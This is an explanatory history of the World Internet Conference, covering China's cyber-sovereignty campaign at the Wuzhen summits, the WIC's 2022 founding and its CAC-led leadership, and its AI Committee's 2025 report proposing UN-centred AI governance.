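# The World Internet Conference and its work on artificial intelligence

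## 2014 to 2021: the Wuzhen Summit and China's case for national control of the internet

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is an international organization headquartered in Beijing. It holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, a canal town in the eastern province of Zhejiang, and has standing committees on artificial intelligence, e-commerce and the digitalization of cultural heritage. Zhuang Rongwen, who chaired the WIC when its council met in November 2025, was also director of China's internet regulator, according to China Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper. The WIC was founded on 12 July 2022, according to its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). Before then, the name referred only to the summit, which the regulator launched in 2014 and used to argue that each state should control the internet inside its own borders.

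### The regulator and its doctrine

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), sets and enforces the rules on what Chinese websites may publish, issues licences, can fine or close a business, and sends news media instructions on what to report. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a unit inside the government's information office. In February 2014 the Chinese Communist Party under Xi Jinping created a leading group to direct internet policy across the ministries, and the State Internet Information Office became that group's executive arm and took its present English name. The leading group has since become the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC is both a state agency and a Party office, with one staff under two names, and all its directors have also been deputy heads of the Party's propaganda department. Creemers (2014),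 in *China's Internet Gambit*, judged the CAC to be as powerful as that department by the end of 2014. Lu Wei, the CAC's director from 2013 to 2016, made the summit his project.

Lu promoted cyber sovereignty there, the doctrine that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. The World Internet Conference's *Network Sovereignty* (2019) defines it as the natural extension of national sovereignty into cyberspace. Under this definition, a state has supreme power at home over networks, the information they carry, and the people and firms that use them, and it governs them independently of outsiders.

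Creemers described a narrower aim than cutting China off. He divided the internet into three layers: content at the top, cables and machines at the bottom, and between them the shared protocols and addresses that let any computer reach any other. China had mostly supported the middle layer, but its officials rejected the idea that content should be equally open everywhere. Creemers thought they had a point, since national laws on libel, privacy and hate speech already differed, and citizens ought to have a say in the rules of their own country. The last argument is weaker for China, where citizens have no vote on what the CAC blocks.

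A second dispute concerned who makes the rules that all countries share. In multilateral governance, governments make them, usually through the United Nations, while in multistakeholder governance they share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. The clearest case is domain names, which all depend on one worldwide directory. Whoever controls the top of that directory decides which endings, such as .com or .cn, exist and who runs them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, coordinates the directory. Businesses, technical experts and user groups work out its policies, and governments advise through their own committee.

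Until 1 October 2016, however, the US government kept formal oversight of these functions, a position that the multistakeholder model denied to every other state. The US then gave up that role and left ICANN answerable to its own community, whereas a multilateral remedy would have put governments jointly in charge. Philip Corwin, a lawyer active in ICANN, argued in CircleID's *ICANN Hugs China’s Multilateral Internet Governance Initiative* (2016) that no compromise was possible, because either governments lead and the rest advise, or the reverse. But private management and one government's oversight had coexisted at ICANN for years, which is evidence against so sharp a choice. According to Creemers, China's actual proposal was also modest, giving the governments' advisory committee a larger role.

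### The declaration that failed

The first summit ran from 19 to 21 November 2014. Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and ICANN sent representatives, but no senior US official came. In a message to the opening, Xi Jinping proposed an international system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency". The organizers let guests use Facebook and Twitter, which China's Great Firewall normally blocks. According to Amnesty International, police outside the venue detained seven people who were demanding access to banned websites. *Intranet sovereignty* (2017), a chapter in GISWatch's civil-society yearbook on internet policy, gives the fullest outside account of the summit's early years.

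Around eleven o'clock on the second night, guests found a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under their hotel room doors. According to a covering note, "many speakers and participants" had suggested such a text. Guests had until eight the next morning to request changes, but many participants had already checked out, as Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors* reported.

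The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) reproduced all nine points. Most were uncontroversial, such as more bandwidth for developing countries, action against cybercrime, easier online trade and protection of children. The second point, which mattered most to the hosts, committed signatories to respect the "Internet sovereignty of all countries" and each country's right to govern the internet. The seventh, on spreading "positive energy", used a phrase familiar from Party campaigns to restrict speech online.

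One written objection survives in full, a letter that Izumi Aizu, a Japanese academic and civil-society delegate, sent to the organizers on the last morning. Mueller (2014) forwarded it to a public mailing list in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. Aizu thanked the hosts for a conference he had enjoyed, but wrote that a draft declaration issued at midnight with a morning deadline contradicted the summit's motto of an internet "shared and governed by all". He added that the text left out both the multistakeholder approach and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In talks that night, Lu claimed there was already a consensus because some guests had agreed. Western representatives rejected this, and Lu reportedly walked out. No one mentioned the declaration at the closing ceremony.

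Creemers, who was fairly sympathetic to the Chinese position, thought the method would have upset people whatever the text contained. He was unsure whether Lu had planned it or had got carried away because the conference was going well. In his letter, Aizu complained at greater length about the substance than about the timing, which suggests that more time would have softened the reaction without producing agreement.

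Chinese officials pursued the same aim elsewhere. In January 2015 China, Russia and four Central Asian states sent the United Nations a draft code of conduct that described authority over public internet policy as "the sovereign right of States". That September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Chinese government asked US technology firms to pledge in writing to store Chinese users' data in China and do nothing to harm China's national security. Amnesty International's *Tech companies must reject China’s repressive internet rules* (2015) lists the request for pledges as the second such attempt, after the failed declaration.

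### Xi's speech and the Wuzhen Initiative

The organizers moved the second summit from October to 16 December 2015 so that Xi could open it in person. More than 2,000 people attended, including the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2015) based his case on the United Nations Charter, under which all states are equally sovereign. Xi argued that this principle applies to every kind of relation between states, including those in cyberspace, so each country may choose its own way of regulating the internet and should have an equal part in writing international rules. He said the existing rules hardly reflected the wishes of most countries. He also warned against "cyber hegemony", a charge that Chinese officials usually direct at the United States and that had gained force since Edward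 Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013.

Xi also argued that, within each country, users have a right to exchange ideas but freedom needs order, which the law must provide. The Charter gives this argument less support. Its principle of sovereign equality protects governments from one another but does not settle how much a government may hide from its own citizens. That question falls under human rights law, which Xi did not bring up.

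The speech also introduced the slogan that has been the summit's theme ever since, a "community with a shared future in cyberspace" ("common destiny" in early translations). Xi made five proposals under it, on network building, cultural exchange, the digital economy, security and governance. For governance he wanted "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", and he named companies, technical communities, non-government institutions and individual citizens among the parties. Lu later described the community in a Party journal as a system in which all countries had equal rights to participate, develop and govern, which suggests that including these parties was not a concession to the multistakeholder side. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic critics, read the vocabulary in the same way, writing that "democratic" meant one country, one vote.

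Little of this was new to specialists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Internet Conference* (2015) identified a proposed convention against cyberterrorism as the new element. The general press treated the doctrine itself as news. A Reuters report carried by Business Insurance described a "new status quo" in which nations control the flow of information.

Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, noted that Lu had said beforehand there would be no declaration this time. On the last day the organizing committee instead published a "Wuzhen Initiative" in its own name, which needed no signatures. Its five points, as translated in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), closely follow Xi's proposals. The text still calls for respect for national sovereignty and a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system. But it is milder than the 2014 draft in that it mentions people's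 basic rights online and supports a greater role for businesses, civil organizations and technical communities. Aizu had complained of roughly these omissions.

### The advisory committee and ICANN

The larger surprise was a 31-person advisory committee co-chaired by Jack Ma, founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Fadi Chehadé, the chief executive of ICANN. A senior Microsoft executive and the head of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry also joined. Chehadé agreed to advise the leading advocate of the rival model while ICANN was still separating from US oversight.

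Chehadé (2015), in *My Transition from ICANN CEO, an Update*, replied that he had accepted the post in a personal capacity, for the period after he left ICANN in March 2016, and would use it to argue for multistakeholder governance and a single open internet. He wrote that the committee would first meet in the summer of 2016. But China Daily's *High-level advisory committee established for World Internet Conference* (2015), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, had already stated that the committee held its first meeting in Wuzhen during the summit. According to the preamble of the Wuzhen Initiative, the committee also discussed that text. Tonkin, in *Follow-up from the Word Internet Conference in China*, a message from an ICANN board member, confirms that Chehadé attended the summit as chief executive and that the board held its briefing call with him after the organizers' announcement.

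Three Republican senators, Ted Cruz, James Lankford and Mike Lee, raised the discrepancy in letters to ICANN. In *ICANN Is Stonewalling the U.S. Congress* (2016), from Cruz's office, they asked whether the committee had met in Wuzhen, whether Chehadé took part, and whether he should stay out of the talks on ending US oversight. ICANN's chair, Steve Crocker, answered that there was no conflict of interest because no money was involved. He also told reporters that the summit was "not controlled by the Chinese government", which is hard to reconcile with the CAC's role as organizer. *ICANN China "conflict" denied as Cruz looks for dirt*, from the trade news site Domain Incite, criticized the senators too. It called the idea that the transition could give China control over censorship "ludicrous", and noted that some governments thought the plan weakened them. The transition went ahead in October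 2016.

### Who came, who stayed away and why

Hong Kong Free Press' *Not shared by all* (2015) reported that the summit's motto promised a world "shared and governed by all", but that New York Times reporter Paul Mozur wrote that the organizers had excluded his paper for the second year running. Reporters Without Borders and the anti-censorship organization GreatFire backed a boycott. SC Media's *Non-profits call for boycott of Chinese summit* quoted GreatFire's co-founder, who called those who attended "complicit actors in the Chinese censorship regime". Amnesty International's statement asked Apple, Google, Facebook and other firms to "say no" to China's internet rules rather than calling for a boycott, though some accounts list it among the boycott's supporters.

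Lu answered the critics at a press briefing a week before the opening. "Freedom is our goal. Order is our means," he said, according to a Reuters report that HuffPost ran as *China defends internet censorship*. He compared the country to a house whose owner may choose the guests, and cited the rapid growth of China's online market as evidence that controls were not excessive. That growth shows that censorship and commerce can coexist, but it is not evidence about the treatment of the lawyers and activists whom Amnesty listed as being on trial or in detention for what they had posted.

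Foreign companies were drawn by a market of some 650 million users. Other foreign guests hoped to exert influence by taking part. James Seng, who presented a statement from members of the internet community at the 2014 summit, believed that it had made "good progress" towards a more open internet in China. The Internet Governance Project accepted most of this case for engagement, agreeing that contact exposes Chinese participants to other views. But it argued that ICANN and the regional address registries already provided such contact without lending outsiders' names to a government's campaign. It also pointed out that foreign guests in 2015 had passwords for unfiltered Wi-Fi while Chinese reporters did not.

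### From Cook and Pichai to the pandemic

Lu left office in June 2016, and the third summit that November was smaller. The Internet Governance Project (2016) counted about 1,600 attendees. Guests no longer had an unfiltered internet connection. GISWatch found that only three of the 49 people named on the agenda were from outside China.

American attendance peaked in 2017, when Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google both spoke. Apple had much to protect in China, and that July, at the government's request, it had removed from its Chinese app store the programs that let users get around the firewall. Google's search engine remained blocked there. No American executive of Cook's or Pichai's rank attended in 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reasserts its right to manage the internet its own way*. By then Lu was in prison awaiting trial on corruption charges. In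 2019 Google, Twitter, Facebook and Apple skipped the event, according to Gross (2019) in *The Week in Internet News*.

Artificial intelligence appeared on the programme in these years, mainly as a product to exhibit. The chairman of the chipmaker Qualcomm's Chinese business gave a keynote on 5G networks and AI in 2017, and a year later Xinhua used the summit to introduce a computer-generated newsreader. The pandemic reduced the 2020 meeting to a two-day Internet Development Forum on 23 and 24 November, which focused on the digital economy and technology for fighting the epidemic. The full summit returned in September 2021, partly online and still under the "shared future" slogan.

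## 2022 to 2023: the summit becomes an international organization

On 12 July 2022, at a ceremony in Beijing, six founders launched the WIC as a permanent membership organization with its own secretariat, to run the Wuzhen Summit and hold regional and specialist meetings during the rest of the year. Li, in *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, reported that Xi sent a congratulatory letter and that Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, would lead the new body. Huang Kunming, a Politburo member and head of the Party's propaganda department, told the audience that the WIC answered a "wide call of the international community" for dialogue, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022).

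Until then, the CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government had hosted the summit in their own names. The WIC now hosts it, and the province still organizes it. For the 2026 summit, 新华网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行* (2026) also listed two United Nations bodies as supporters, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

### The founders and the legal form

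The WIC published no list of founding members at the time of the ceremony, but it has since named the six bodies that started it. It spells the last one "Zhijiang Lab" in its standard notice, while the World Internet Conference (2023) used "Zhejiang Lab" in its list of initial members.

| Founder | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| GSMA | London-based trade association of mobile network operators | Its member companies, which include China's three big state-owned operators |
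| CNCERT | China's national computer emergency response team | The CAC |
| CNNIC | The registry for .cn domain names | The CAC |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company, listed in New York and Hong Kong | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most of the board |
| Tencent | The company behind WeChat, listed in Hong Kong | Its management; the largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company |
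| Zhejiang Lab | Research institute in Hangzhou | The Zhejiang government, which set it up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba |

GSMA is the only founder from outside China. Of the other five, the CAC controls two outright and regulates two more, Alibaba and Tencent. The fifth, Zhejiang Lab, is backed by the provincial government that organizes the summit. Alibaba and Tencent are private companies, but in 2022 they were coming out of a long regulatory campaign against China's big technology firms and had little reason to refuse a request from the CAC.

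The WIC's members are companies, institutes, associations and individuals. It has no treaty and no member states, so a government that sends a minister to Wuzhen takes on no obligation there, and the WIC cannot make binding rules. The term "international organization" usually suggests a body that governments create by treaty, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The members of such a body are states, which vote on its budget and leadership, and it has legal standing under international law.

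Like ICANN, the WIC is not based on a treaty. Chinese officials had long opposed ICANN's tie to the US government. The WIC has global ambitions, but it is based in Beijing and chaired by a serving Chinese regulator, which is a closer tie than the US government had to ICANN's board even before 2016. The stakes are much lower, however, because the WIC does not run any part of the internet.

### Members, council and secretariat

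The World Internet Conference (2024) sorts its members into six categories on its membership page:

- Initial members are the six founders.
- Senior members and ordinary members, two separate grades, are organizations with significant influence in internet-related fields.
- Individual members are experts, industry figures, current or former heads of important international organizations, and selected graduates of the WIC's youth leadership programme.
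- Cooperation members are small and medium-sized companies at least two years old, from developing countries other than China.
- Non-profit members must also have existed for two years.

Applicants fill in a form online. The page lists no fees and does not explain how senior members differ from ordinary ones. Members can attend the summit, join "government-enterprise exchange activities", work on the WIC's committees, receive its research and use its publicity channels. An earlier list of benefits from the World Internet Conference (2022) also includes priority access to important meetings, but neither list includes a vote.

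Membership has grown since the founding, when state media counted more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries. The WIC counted nearly 140 from around 30 countries in June 2024, and 190 from around 40 in a description of itself that it updated after that November's summit (World Internet Conference, 2024). It did not break down the total by country or type, so members could be spread evenly across the 40 countries, or a large majority could be Chinese, with a few from each of the other countries.

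The members admitted in late 2024 give some idea of the mix. One new non-profit member was the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, a Tanzanian organization for legislators from across the continent (World Internet Conference, 2024). Another was a telecommunications training centre in Uruguay with offices in three other Latin American countries (World Internet Conference, 2024). The web company of China's state broadcaster also joined (World Internet Conference, 2024), as did David Ferguson, a British editor. Ferguson would count as a foreign member by nationality, but he has worked since 2010 for the Foreign Languages Press, a Chinese state publisher (World Internet Conference, 2025).

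Three bodies run the organization. The General Assembly is the supreme decision-making body but meets only once every five years. The Council is in charge between its meetings, and the Secretariat does the daily work. There is also a High-level Advisory Committee, which has the same name as the one ICANN's chief executive joined in 2015. According to China Daily, the Council met in November 2025 and adopted the annual work report, created two committees and confirmed new leaders for a third. It also approved a list of new members, so the Council decides who may join the General Assembly. The meeting was the eighth session of the "First Council", so the original Council was still in office more than three years after the organization was founded.

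The WIC's description of this structure omits the names of the Council's members, who elects them, how the chair and secretary-general get their posts, and where the money comes from. An outsider would need these details to judge the WIC's independence. ICANN, by comparison, publishes its budget and bylaws, and the bylaws set out which groups choose each director.

### Zhuang Rongwen and Ren Xianliang

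Both of the WIC's leading officers come from the system that regulates the Chinese internet. Zhuang, born in Fujian province in 1961, held government posts there until 2010, when he moved to Beijing to work in the office for overseas Chinese affairs. He became a deputy director of the CAC in 2015. In April 2018 he also became a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department and head of the national press and publishing regulator, and that August he became the CAC's director. He joined the Party's Central Committee in 2022. GMT8 Press' *The Ministerial Conference of the Asia-Pacific Summit of the World Internet Conference* (2026) still described him as the WIC's chairman in April 2026.

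Ren Xianliang, the secretary-general, worked in the Party's propaganda department in Shaanxi province before becoming a deputy director of the CAC under Lu Wei. In 2018 he took charge of the China Federation of Internet Societies, a group of Chinese industry associations and foundations that the CAC oversees. He was still the WIC's secretary-general in September 2026.

The vice-chair is Francis Gurry, an Australian lawyer who led WIPO until 2020. He spoke at the WIC's Asia-Pacific meeting in Hong Kong in April 2026 (World Internet Conference, 2026). Gurry brings contacts and standing, but it is unclear what powers a vice-chair has.

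### Is it an arm of the Chinese state?

David Bandurski published the sharpest criticism of the new body two days after the ceremony, in the China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022). Bandurski directs the project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. He argued that the leadership wanted to change the values behind internet governance, putting the interests of states above individuals' rights to access, expression and participation. If other countries accepted those values, China's censorship and surveillance would no longer count as rights violations, because the rights would belong to the state.

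Bandurski also predicted that the secretariat would "in all likelihood" operate directly from within the CAC, which would make the WIC part of the Party's external propaganda system. He expected Chinese managers and experts to fill the committees, alongside "unwitting foreign faces" who told themselves that they were only lobbying or networking. He wanted outsiders to press for transparency and hold those who joined responsible, and he proposed a "WIC Hall of Shame".

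Much of what has happened since fits the prediction. The CAC's director chairs the organization, and one of his former colleagues runs the secretariat. Four CAC deputy directors attended the WIC's New Year reception in December 2025, according to China Daily's *WIC holds 2026 New Year reception in Beijing* (2025). At the 2026 summit, the CAC hosted a forum in its own name with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as 李 (2026) reports in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行*. This doesn't establish who employs or pays the secretariat's staff, which was Bandurski's specific claim. But the chair, the secretary-general's background and the two founders under the CAC are enough to conclude that the regulator directs the WIC.

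His description of the foreigners is less convincing. The World Internet Conference's *Individual Members* (2023) lists 33 people, about half of them from outside China. The foreign members include Jun Murai and Kilnam Chon, who built the first computer networks in Japan and South Korea, Louis Pouzin of France, whose research shaped the internet's basic design, and Paul Wilson, then head of the Asia-Pacific address registry. They had spent decades arguing over who should run the internet, and they almost certainly knew China's position. The list also includes Fang Binxing, the engineer widely known as the father of the Great Firewall.

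In Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*, internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis wrote that Beijing hoped the WIC would displace the existing multistakeholder forums. He thought this unlikely in the short term because few governments wanted China to write the rules, and China itself still depended on ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an engineers' standards body, to advance its agenda. He expected the discussion to stay at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting open to companies and civil society, though he thought the forum had produced few concrete results in 17 years. He also thought China could do more damage by exporting surveillance equipment, networks and regulation piecemeal than by persuading anyone to adopt its whole model.

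On the first point he has been right so far. In June 2025 Ren met ICANN's chief executive at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway and thanked ICANN for a decade of taking part in the Wuzhen Summit, according to China Daily's *Ren Xianliang meets with ICANN president & CEO* (2025). An organization behaves this way when it wants recognition from the older bodies and cannot replace them. Komaitis's statement that civil society is "neither invited nor welcome" is too strong, since a few civil society delegates attended from the start and the WIC now admits non-profits. A fairer objection is that the Council chooses which non-profits to admit.

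The WIC does not answer the charge of state control in detail. It says that the platform started in China but "belongs to the internet community of the world". It promises dialogue among "multi-stakeholders", a term used by the side that China opposed in the 2010s, and its listed tasks include helping poorer countries with networks and digital skills.

Foreign participants give practical reasons for joining. At the founding ceremony, John Hoffman, chief executive of GSMA Ltd., said that his organization had co-organized the summit for several years and had seen the "incredible power of collaboration and partnership" in shaping the mobile internet (World Internet Conference, 2022). GSMA also has a commercial interest in joining, because China is the world's largest mobile market. Others join for access to officials. China Daily's *World Internet Conference holds Member Representative Symposium*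 describes a November 2023 meeting that brought Hoffman, Chon, the British Standards Institution and an Indian youth organization together with Zhuang and one of his deputies. Governments cannot join, but they attend for similar reasons. Ministerial officials from more than ten countries, including Saudi Arabia, Zambia and Tonga, attended the Hong Kong meeting in April 2026.

The Internet Governance Project had objected to the summit's earlier advisory committee, arguing that foreigners could engage with China elsewhere without lending it their names. The argument is stronger now that the WIC is a permanent organization, because members lend their names all year rather than for a three-day summit. It is weaker for small African or Latin American groups, which may have few other invitations to meet officials and large technology companies.

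The WIC's members and audience are international, but its leadership is Chinese, and its published structure gives foreign members no way to change that.

### Generative AI and the initiative of 2023

Artificial intelligence was the new organization's first substantial subject. In late June 2023 the WIC held the Nishan Dialogue, a meeting in Qufu on cultural exchange in "the age of AI". One of its aims was to set up an AI working group, which first met in Beijing on 30 August with nearly 40 scholars and experts. The group's task was to write a report on generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) in time for the Wuzhen Summit that November.

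According to the World Internet Conference's *WIC establishes working group to promote AI development* (2023), the secretariat began by presenting the work plan, and experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) then explained the framework of the report. CAICT is a research institute under China's industry ministry and does much of the technical groundwork for the country's AI standards and policy. It had drawn up the outline before the group's first meeting, though members could comment and the WIC invited suggestions from outside.

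Two weeks earlier, on 15 August, China's rules for public generative AI services had taken effect. The rules, which the CAC issued with six other agencies, require providers to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". The WIC's group took a broader and less contentious line. Its members agreed that systems such as ChatGPT were changing the economy and society, and they hoped to build an industry consensus on developing them safely and reliably and on dealing with the risks together. The group's work led to a research report and a consensus document on responsible generative AI, which came out at the November summit as voluntary guidance for the profession.

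The Chinese government set out its own position on 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The CAC published the text. Some of it would fit in almost any country's AI principles: AI should serve human welfare and stay under human control, developers should protect personal data and avoid discrimination, and governments should test AI systems and regulate them according to risk.

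The rest of the initiative concerns relations between states. It calls on companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It says every state, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back, a fairly clear reference to American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which the US government had tightened the day before. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries.

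The working group and the initiative both aimed to make AI safe while continuing to develop it, and both called for international cooperation, but they addressed different audiences. The working group sought agreement among researchers and companies, and its stated task did not include export controls, sovereignty or a United Nations institution. The initiative applied Xi's 2015 position on the internet to AI.

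In a video message to the opening of the November summit in Wuzhen, Xi offered to work with other countries to carry out the initiative. The working group published its report at the same event. A week earlier, China had also joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit hosted by the British government. The WIC had already announced in August that a specialized committee would succeed the working group, and it set up the AI Committee in November 2024.

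## 2024 to 2025: the AI Committee and its reports on safety and standards

The AI Committee first met in Wuzhen on 20 November 2024, during that year's summit. It succeeded the working group of 2023 and became the WIC's first permanent specialist branch, with more than 170 members from research institutes, companies, think tanks and professional associations. The WIC described the committee's purpose as international cooperation on AI, coordinated governance and wider sharing of the technology's benefits. Jiang and Cao (2024), citing a CAC statement in *Wuzhen Summit*, reported a more national aim, which was to help promote China's perspective on how to govern AI. Their newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba and had no obvious reason to understate the committee's independence.

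### Leaders and programs

The meeting elected Wang Jian as chief chair. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, which ties him to two of the WIC's six founders. The World Internet Conference (2025) lists five co-chairs and 27 vice-chairs below him. The co-chairs are the computer scientists Wendy Hall of Southampton and Schahram Dustdar of Vienna, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, Zhou Hongyi of the Chinese security company 360, and Zeng Yi. Three of the vice-chairs are executives in the Chinese operations of AMD, Cisco and SAP. Only one vice-chair, Mohamed Ben Amor of the Arab ICT Organization, comes from an organization based outside China.

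Zeng is a co-chair of the committee and co-lead of its safety program. Wang is the only chief chair, and Zeng shares the program with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. CRI Online's *WIC Releases Report on AI Governance* (2025) gave Zeng's titles correctly, but China Daily's *WIC releases report on AI governance* (2025), which carried the same announcement, called him chair of the committee and head of the program. He was still co-chair and co-lead in March 2026, when he chaired a meeting on the committee's next report, about frontier AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). His main posts are at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where he is dean.

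The committee has three programs. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the one on safety and governance. Wei Kai and John Higgins lead the Standards Program. Wei is from CAICT, the institute that drew up the outline for the 2023 working group, and Higgins is a British technology-policy figure who chairs the International AI Governance Association. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua leads the Industry Program, which held meetings on AI in science and health in 2025. All the 2025 reports came from the other two programs.

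### How a report is made

Each program brings together WIC member organizations, invited experts and observers. The roster the WIC published for the safety program has 24 member organizations, 12 invited experts and one observer, the Chinese AI company MiniMax. A small group writes a draft, and the program then presents it at a seminar.

The World Internet Conference (2025) described one such seminar, held in Beijing on 20 March 2025. Zeng introduced the draft to more than 30 people, some of them online. China Mobile, Tencent's foundation, Lenovo and the Arab ICT Organization presented projects as case studies. Commenters included UNESCO's East Asia office, an advisory council to an Uzbek ministry and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Program members also sent written recommendations. The final version came out 25 days after the seminar.

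The standards report took longer. The World Internet Conference (2025) reported that the program held meetings in March and June 2025 and reviewed a draft on 9 September, with comments from the British Standards Institution and companies such as Lenovo and Nokia Shanghai Bell. The report was published in November. The WIC's accounts of these meetings record praise and the topics people raised, but no disagreements, so an outsider cannot tell how much the consultation changed the text.

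### Who wrote the main report

Zeng, Wang and colleagues released the committee's most ambitious work, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, on 8 November 2025. Besides the two co-leads, it credits people from 44 organizations. Sorted by type and location, they divide as follows:

| Type | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | 0 | 1 |
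| Universities | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Research institutes and think tanks | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Associations, public bodies and the WIC itself | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **3** | **10** |

Seven in ten of the organizations are therefore from mainland China. This counts Nokia Shanghai Bell as a mainland company, although Finland's Nokia controls it. Three of the ten organizations from elsewhere are German universities, and the others include a Brazilian university, Moscow's institute for training diplomats and Sri Lanka's emergency team. No American AI developer took part, though the footnotes cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list also covers anyone who "provided contents or comments", so a listed contributor may have supplied anything from a single remark to a chapter.

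The drafting was more concentrated, with all 14 members of the writing group at institutions in Beijing. Zeng and four others came from his own institutes, seven people from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two from the WIC. Ó hÉigeartaigh was not in the group, but he is listed second in the suggested citation and presented the report with Zeng in Wuzhen. This suggests that he was willing to support the report publicly, but it is not evidence that he wrote any particular passage or that the report represents Cambridge's position.

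### The risks and the 7,900 incidents

Zeng and colleagues begin with the speed of AI development. Governments take years to negotiate international rules, while models change from month to month and sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted. Developers still struggle to defend models against inputs designed to make them fail. People also misuse AI to commit deepfake fraud, invent statements by politicians and profile individuals. The gravest risks they describe are failures of energy, transport or financial systems that spread across borders, autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict, and highly capable AI that escapes human control and threatens human survival. Chinese officials and companies often present AI as a tool for development, so it matters that a body chaired by the CAC's director published a paper treating this threat to human survival as a serious possibility.

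The statistics are weaker than the argument. One is the 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, but the agency was counting all cyberattacks, not only those that used AI. The most striking figure is a nearly twentyfold rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024.

That figure comes from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) did the analysis in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, and nine of the index's 13 authors were also in the WIC report's writing group. The monitor collects news stories about AI and groups those that describe the same event. It covers hazards, which are events that could have caused harm, as well as incidents (OECD, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*).

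A count based on news reports can rise because AI does more damage, because more people use it, or because journalists write about it more. All three probably happened after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nobody can separate their effects on the count without a measure of AI use or of the volume of AI news.

The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each entry, recorded far fewer incidents, with 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures cited by RockCyber, a security consultancy. The 2024 total was 56% higher than the year before. This database is limited to real harms and near misses and also shows an increase, so harm has probably grown. But the OECD-based total for 2024 is about 34 times as large, so the number depends largely on how incidents are defined and collected. The twentyfold rise measures reporting and is poor evidence of how fast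 harm has grown.

### Lessons from nuclear power, climate and trade

Zeng and colleagues looked for a remedy in international bodies from other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and also helps countries run them safely, which suggests that states accept checks more readily when they come with assistance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the science repeatedly, so policy can follow the evidence as it changes. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has binding procedures for settling disputes. The World Health Organization's health regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. Aviation and shipping have common technical standards and accident investigations.

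The comparison is useful, and the paper accepts that AI would need new arrangements because it changes faster and crosses more sectors. But the paper mostly describes how these systems are meant to work. It credits the WTO with efficient and fair trade but omits that the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others, which makes it an awkward model for a system meant to treat countries equally. Both cases are relevant to AI because the most powerful countries would again have the most to give up.

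### The case for a system centred on the United Nations

Zeng and colleagues propose the United Nations because almost every state belongs to it and its Charter gives it legitimacy that smaller groups lack. They support this with a count of the countries taking part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Most of those 118 were in the global South, a loose term for developing countries.

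The first step would be a new mechanism to coordinate the work of UN bodies under a common agenda, based on the Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024. UNESCO handles AI ethics, the International Telecommunication Union handles technical standards, and other UN offices deal with human rights and digital policy. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would classify risks and give early warnings. Experts would discuss routine problems, specialist organizations would handle those in their own sectors, and ministers or national leaders would take up the most serious.

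Later, the General Assembly could authorize a stronger platform, built around the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It would set standards, share information about risks and have some oversight power. International conventions would gradually turn voluntary commitments into obligations.

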